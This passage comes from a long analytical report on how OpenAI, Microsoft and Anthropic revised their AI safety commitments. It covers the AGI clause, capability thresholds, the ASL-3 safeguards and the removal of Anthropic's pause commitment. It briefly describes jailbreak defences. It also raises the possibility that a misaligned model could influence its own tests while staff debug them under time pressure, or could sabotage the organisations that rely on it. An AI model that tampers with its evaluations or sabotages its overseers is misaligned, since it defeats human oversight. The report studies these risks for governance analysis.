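The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found it unclear which definition the panel would use. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

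The restructuring also turned the nonprofit, whose board was once supposed to decide when AGI had been reached, into the OpenAI Foundation, a minority shareholder in OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The announcement says only that "OpenAI" would declare AGI, without naming a body. The deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. This left the reported $100 billion test without an obvious basis, because the figure came from the maximum that capped investors could earn. The companies never published a replacement, and in February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition had not changed.

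### The removal of the clause in April 2026

The last renegotiation began with a dispute about cloud computing. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, through its cloud service. Part of Amazon's money reportedly depended on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI, which would have given OpenAI another financial reason to declare AGI. Microsoft feared that the Amazon plan breached its contract with OpenAI, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Altman and Nadella personally negotiated a solution.

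OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 27 April without mentioning AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider, although its products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a 20% share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. GeekWire reports that the companies removed the clause.

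| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | No one; the published terms do not depend on AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Cover only pre-AGI technology | Run through 2032, including models built after AGI | Run through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Covers only pre-AGI technology | Ends at AGI | Ended |
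| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share, under terms that covered only pre-AGI technology | End when the panel verifies AGI | Run through 2030, up to a cap |

The payments are capped at $38 billion, according to GeekWire, citing a report in The Information. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after taking in $190 billion. At its late-2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year, that would take a little under four years, so the payments would stop some months before the end of 2030. OpenAI gave up the option of declaring AGI to end the payments sooner, and in return got a limit on the total and the freedom to sell through Amazon.

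Microsoft gave up exclusivity when exclusivity was losing value. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, "which arguably is the industry leader now".

The timing fits the Larkfield example, in which a company becomes more tempted to rewrite a rule as the rule becomes more likely to constrain it. In 2019 AGI seemed remote, and granting the clause required little sacrifice. After the Amazon investment, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore making no new deals that would end when AGI arrived.

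### Safety measure or bargaining chip

The clause can be seen as a safety measure because it affected who would control the most powerful system. If OpenAI had built AGI and its board had judged it too dangerous to sell, Microsoft might still have been entitled to use it under a licence. The clause removed that possibility and left the decision with a nonprofit that had no duty to make money for investors. The *Financial Times* report similarly described the clause's purpose as protecting the technology from misuse for commercial ends. The October 2025 terms reopened the question of who would control such a system, since nobody outside the companies knows what "appropriate safety guardrails" would let OpenAI withhold.

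But the clause placed no requirements on OpenAI itself, such as testing, safeguards or a delay. OpenAI could have declared AGI, cut Microsoft off, and begun selling the system to everyone else the same day. The clause changed who could profit from AGI, which helps safety only if the party that keeps control is more careful than the one that loses it. The events of November 2023 make it doubtful that the nonprofit's board could have withheld a valuable system from Microsoft for long.

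The record after 2022 mostly supports the bargaining reading. The companies reportedly added a profit test to the contract in the year of the $10 billion investment. They added the panel and Microsoft's rights after AGI in the restructuring that OpenAI needed for its funding, and they removed the clause in a settlement over cloud sales. Each change favoured Microsoft, and OpenAI got money or commercial freedom around the same time. The companies thus weakened the trigger in stages before deleting it, first by making the threshold harder to meet and then by reducing the consequences of meeting it.

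Poor drafting is a more innocent explanation, but it explains why OpenAI and Microsoft would want a clearer test better than it explains the changes they made. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague early contracts led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a named place. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a vague trigger and good reason to avoid a similar fight, and they could have named particular tasks or published the panel's criteria. Instead, they chose a profit figure, then a panel with no public criteria, and then removed the trigger altogether.

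The clause probably began as a sincere limit on commercial control and became a bargaining chip once OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money. By the time it was removed, its loss may have reduced safety only slightly. One benefit is that Microsoft no longer has a contractual reason to deny that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's own safety duties are in its Preparedness Framework and were never part of this contract. The framework sets thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, not for AGI.

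### The charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more demanding promise in its 2018 charter, a year before the Microsoft deal. It said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would start assisting it. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for acting.

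This capability trigger depends on a rival's progress. Taken literally, it would require OpenAI to stop competing for its most important market, which is about as expensive as a required action can be. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. The cap on Microsoft's returns has since been removed.

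It is now unclear whether the promise still holds. On 26 April 2026, the day before the AGI clause ended, OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omits it. The new statement does not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, may go too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a much weaker commitment than promising to stop competing with a rival and help it.

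OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. Neither the charter nor the new principles mentions OpenAI doing so, and the company still competes with every other leading developer, although it might have approached a rival privately. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is the kind of project the charter describes, and that OpenAI should now assist it.

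If AGI is as near as Altman says, Anthropic could plausibly meet the two-year condition. OpenAI could reply that it is closer to AGI than Anthropic is, or that Anthropic does not share its values or is not careful enough. The charter names no one else to judge these claims, and unlike Microsoft under the AGI clause, a rival hoping for OpenAI's help has no contract to enforce.

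## Anthropic's capability thresholds in use, May 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's most demanding promise was the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied only to its own models and stood until February 2026. In the nine months before removing the commitment, Anthropic raised its safeguards once, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It decided that its later models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, had not reached the next thresholds.

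### How the policy worked

Until October 2024, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and its safeguards. Anthropic then revised the policy so that the levels described only safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. Every model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, the baseline, which required Anthropic to protect model weights from opportunistic theft and to train models to refuse dangerous requests.

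Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 security and misuse safeguards |
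| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 for both, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from models with misaligned goals are acceptably low |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

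The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5 is the most precisely defined, as a year in which AI progresses as much as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with more efficient methods. It estimated that computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' progress in one means an increase of 35², or roughly a thousandfold.

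Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Testers were to use versions of the model without safety training and to allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have. If Anthropic could not make a convincing case, it was supposed to treat the threshold as crossed and activate the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, made the decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally chooses most of the board.

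If the ASL-3 safeguards were late and Anthropic had no adequate interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place, although the misuse safeguards could come later. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

The policy also had a marginal-risk clause, which Anthropic could use if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the clause, it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, whereas METR's 2023 proposal required the lobbying to come first. Anthropic mentions no use of the clause in its public log of policy changes.

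### The 2024 revision

Anthropic admitted, when it published the October 2024 version of its policy, that it had missed some of its own requirements during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had run some tests without basic prompting techniques that might have revealed more of the model's ability. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the model and the danger level.

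Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. It said the shorter interval had led to frequent tests at the expense of good ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. It also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Crossing that threshold had required stronger safeguards, but now prompted only more testing and faster preparation.

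Other rules became stricter. Anthropic added the AI research threshold, and it now had to argue that each model was safely below the thresholds instead of relying on tests specified in advance. This mixture of looser and stricter rules, each with a specific reason, fits learning from experience better than it fits commercial pressure. But the changes removed several numbers that outsiders could have held the company to, and later decisions relied more on Anthropic's judgement.

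### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make a model robust against persistent attempts to get dangerous help from it, and to quickly find and fix any weaknesses that let those attempts succeed. It also required strong protection of model weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted hacking by states. It did not require protection against states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against the ten or so private groups with comparable resources.

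Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to CBRN weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

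Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan said that when the company could not rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". The word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because the policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic could not clear. The rule worked as written, triggering the safeguards before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous.

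The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read a user's requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses and generated artificial examples of each. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and planned to patch them within days or weeks. Vetted customers with legitimate scientific work could get exemptions. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

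Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access model weights. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Model weights are very large files, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is easier to catch.

Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers required as "moderate" but gave no figure. It expected them to block some legitimate requests, but only in a narrow range of traffic. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had anticipated in the policy.

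Opus 4 is good evidence that a capability trigger can take effect when a company has a finished model and its rivals are free to launch theirs. It is weaker evidence that a company would meet burdensome requirements, because Anthropic had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to prepare these safeguards and could activate them at launch without a pause. The prospect of a pause may have encouraged that preparation, which would be a success for the policy even though no pause happened.

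### The exception for insiders

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. In the previous version, Anthropic had promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

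The new definition of a "sophisticated" insider covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It could therefore include an ordinary engineer with no particular skill at stealing model weights. Anthropic did not say how many employees met the definition.

Anthropic called the change minor and gave a reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. At CBRN-3, it said, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on every question than from theft of the weights. In its view, the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, it said, the main danger is that AI systems will sabotage the company from within, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

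Critics found this unconvincing. A thief might take a valuable model for commercial reasons and then let it spread, and a stolen model that could automate research might help a less careful developer catch up. Outside hackers often break in through an employee's account, so it is hard to defend against criminals while excluding the employees whose accounts they would most want. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who had already criticised another change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025), considered this one the more significant retreat.

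The timing also left it unclear whether Anthropic had met the old standard. ASL-3 security became mandatory once the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it, and that may have happened before 14 May. If Anthropic's controls met only the new wording, it would have been out of compliance until the change. It could also have complied throughout by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's published explanation does not settle the matter.

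Anthropic weakened the required safeguard by rewriting the rule. It published the change and its reasons before the launch, which counts in its favour. But it cited no new evidence, and it could have made the same argument in March, when it last revised the policy. The change may have reduced security only slightly, since requiring a second person's approval also makes theft harder for employees with access. Still, one would expect a change just before a launch if the old wording had become inconvenient.

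The exception may also cover people outside the company. A later essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the promise to resist corporate espionage includes espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of Anthropic's models run on partners' computers. If a partner's staff count as insiders, the new wording excludes those with access to the relevant systems, so the promise covers less corporate espionage than it appears to.

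### Automated research and the survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026 Anthropic could no longer use its tests to show that its best model was clearly below the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model, that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule out the threshold. To make that judgment, Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It had also surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

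None of the 16 respondents believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company, according to the system card. Anthropic argued that the model lacked the broad, collaborative problem-solving such a job requires over long periods. But some respondents thought the model might already be able to do the job with powerful enough scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one.

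METR later reviewed a risk report that relied on the same survey results, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in much more detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

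Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the result.

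The answer options were a larger problem, because even if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, each would have chosen the most sceptical answer and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also objected to the survey's reference to capabilities "we don't expect to see", and doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

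The employees' estimates of their own productivity show another gap. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the system card's figures, in which gains from using the model ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, which, taken literally, means the typical respondent was twice as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but a model could greatly accelerate AI research while people still set its direction, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking that possibility.

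METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use at launch. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report's evidence alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but allowed it without redactions.

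Under the policy's rule for cases of doubt, Anthropic had good grounds to treat the AI R&D-4 threshold as crossed. It found that the threshold had not been crossed, but still met most of the requirements that a crossing would have triggered. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report, written to the AI R&D-4 standard, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the model's launch. The finding therefore spared Anthropic few requirements, so commercial pressure is a weak explanation for it.

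### Time pressure and hacking ability

Anthropic provided more direct evidence of pressure on the testing itself when it disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software for evaluating that same model. It warned that teams on such compressed schedules might accept code they did not fully understand, and that a misaligned model could use this to influence its own tests. It found no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of this kind. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic now released models every month or two and gave outside testers only days. He thought that ASL-3 was probably enough for this model, but that the system for deciding this had broken down and other companies' systems were worse.

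Anthropic set no threshold for hacking ability. In 2024 it had listed hacking as a capability to watch and said it would decide later whether stronger safeguards were needed. Opus 4.6 then scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and saturated the rest of the company's current cyber tests. Anthropic responded by working on harder tests and better monitoring, but no test result could have required the company to delay the model. A safety framework can therefore miss a danger because it has no threshold for it, even if no one defers or weakens an existing one.

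### Biological weapons and the unfinished ASL-4 standard

Crossing the CBRN-4 threshold would have placed a much heavier burden on Anthropic. The company expected it to require ASL-4, including security against theft by states, and had not yet published what the full standard would involve.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, less than two months before releasing Opus 4, it dropped the part of this promise about tests for the next level. It said that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels and that it would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Lovely asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that the current version did contain thresholds for ASL-4, but that version lacked the detailed warning tests promised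 in 2023. The March 2025 revision, which dropped the promise of those tests, also added the CBRN-4 threshold.

The evidence on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold was mixed. The model beat earlier Claude models across a range of biology tasks. But in a trial with experts, it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made critical errors that left participants with unworkable protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty". The company lacked access to some of the information it needed about who might build CBRN weapons and which abilities they would need from a model.

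Anthropic had resolved its doubts about Opus 4 by adding safeguards, but this time it resolved its doubts by releasing the model under the existing ones. The failed protocols and cost both help explain the difference. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready in May 2025, whereas treating CBRN-4 as crossed would probably have forced Anthropic to hold back its best model. An honest reading of the trial and a commercially convenient one would have led to the same decision. Judging the threshold uncrossed could have saved the company more here than in any other finding from this period.

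Anthropic issued no new version of the policy between May 2025 and 24 February 2026, so it released Opus 4.6 without having specified the safeguards that the next biological threshold would require. Anthropic then removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, before it had to produce those safeguards.

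## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. The company had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It now promises a delay in only two situations, both dependent on its rivals. It has also newly committed to publishing its safety plans and risk assessments. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report.

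### The old and new promises

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Later versions kept the promise in other words. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

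The pause commitment always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it into the marginal-risk clause, which could apply to any rival. Both exceptions let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in response to someone else's actions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it considers necessary for the industry.

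Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old requirements into plans that the company will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

| Danger | Nearest requirement in version 2.2 | What Anthropic now plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
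| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps expert teams make new and worse weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and propose ways to detect such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
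| AI systems sabotage the organisations that rely on them | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk is acceptably low | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case | Research on security, logs of critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering states, insiders and the AI systems themselves, probably with security against theft by states |

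Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. It expects to keep meeting its own industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but makes no such prediction for the other two dangers. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without giving a reason. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the plans it says it will pursue alone.

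The rewrite also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, at a time when Anthropic's tests could no longer easily rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic already met most of the requirements attached to the threshold, so it had little to gain from removing it, even though the timing looks suspicious. It gained more from the changes to the ASL-4 requirements.

### When Anthropic would still delay

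Both remaining promises of delay concern "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could take over or enormously speed up the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid advances could endanger international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, using the measure from its old AI R&D-5 threshold, which is two years of progress in one year.

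One promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which becomes more likely the longer it delays, because competitors can catch up.

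The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

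Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the pathogen rule, adopts these terms and builds a highly capable model. If its two rivals are years behind, it has to wait until it can argue that the model is safe. If both are close behind and well protected, it has to match their protections. If both are close behind and one is careless, or if Larkfield can't tell how careful they are, it can go ahead.

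Under version 2.2, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold led to more safeguards. Uncertainty now mostly leaves Anthropic free to continue, because a delay requires clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safety work. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

The terms also do not cover every biological weapons risk. A model that could help an expert team design a new pathogen but did little to speed up AI research would not count as highly capable, so neither promise of delay would apply to it, however far ahead Anthropic was.

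Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes these promises as a way to signal intentions and thinks their upsides and downsides are both fairly small. He did not want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, because that could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports

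Anthropic now relies mainly on public disclosure in place of the pause commitment. It has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with progress updates. The first goals included finding unconventional ways to secure its systems, keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, and publishing proposals for regulation that tightens as risk increases. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

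Anthropic explains in the policy that it needs public goals because safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Companies rarely acknowledge commercial pressure in their safety frameworks. However, Anthropic risks only embarrassment if it misses a Roadmap goal, while under version 2.2 it could have had to give up a model if a required safeguard was not in place.

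Anthropic has completed at least one of the Roadmap's goals. In February it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report them, and had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable goals get done. It does not test whether Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, because no launch depended on the goal.

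Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models it judges to pose significant additional risks. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Covering internal models is an improvement because a model can be dangerous before its release. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

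A Risk Report can conclude that a model is dangerous and that Anthropic will continue anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe its efforts to secure regulation. As far as Mowshowitz's quotation shows, the old marginal-risk clause did not require the board's approval, so this part of the procedure may be stricter than before.

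Outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leaders judge that the public version leaves out important information. This requirement is a capability trigger, and Anthropic decides whether its conditions have been met. The reviewer sees an almost complete text and can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Karnofsky says the threshold for review would ideally be somewhat lower. He says it is this high partly because of a lack of time, and partly because it is difficult to find a reviewer with no ties to a company whose employees know many people in AI safety and may donate to the field.

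### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

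Anthropic wrote that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level. It feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study by the think tank RAND, which grades the security of model weights on a scale of one to five and calls level 5 "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, however, equate the old ASL-4 security standard with level 4, which the quotation does not cover. Karnofsky's argument does cover level 4. He saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting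 Anthropic's models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Anthropic could have written an easy ASL-4 standard instead, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He said that if Anthropic dropped out while others continued, it would probably "lose relevance as an innovator". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

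Karnofsky's main reason was instead that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could be "extremely damaging to the company" and, in his view, do the public little good. This created an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure.

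This account, from someone who was there and had reason to defend the company, is some of the most direct evidence that an expensive trigger puts pressure on the people who decide whether it has been met. It also makes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed CBRN-4 harder to take on trust, even though the failed laboratory protocols gave the company a good reason for that finding.

Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the pause commitment, so that staff could report a dangerous capability without stopping the company. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and let someone without a stake in the launch decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It would then still have risked a long pause, which Karnofsky opposed in any case. His argument about distorted judgment is therefore separate from his objection to a long pause, and does not by itself justify dropping the commitment.

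He also said that Anthropic did not wait until the old rule was about to apply because a last-minute change would have signalled that companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. He doubted that invoking the marginal-risk clause would have alarmed anyone, because Anthropic would still have lacked convincing evidence of danger. He thought that pausing alone would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

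### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some employees had described the pause commitment as firm. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers.

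Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the policy's lines were, not predicting that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that this quotation was a poor example. But he conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

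The impression mattered because people acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit safety-minded people, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but thought a looser idea that Anthropic would not push the AI frontier had mattered more. He rejected the point about regulation, saying the company had meant its voluntary rules to become a model for law. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

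In the Larkfield example, a company benefits from a promise when it makes it and bears the burden years later. Anthropic's pause commitment followed that pattern, whatever its staff intended in 2023. The company followed its own procedure for revising the policy, and nobody has identified a model that it released in breach of the commitment. But a reasonable person could have joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise, which the company withdrew before it had led to a pause.

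Critics argue that Anthropic should lose trust for removing the commitment, but they do not generally want it to honour the old text for its own sake. Habryka called the text unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz considered it more honest to withdraw the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. He concluded that outsiders should treat the new promises as statements of intent.

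### The assessment from GovAI

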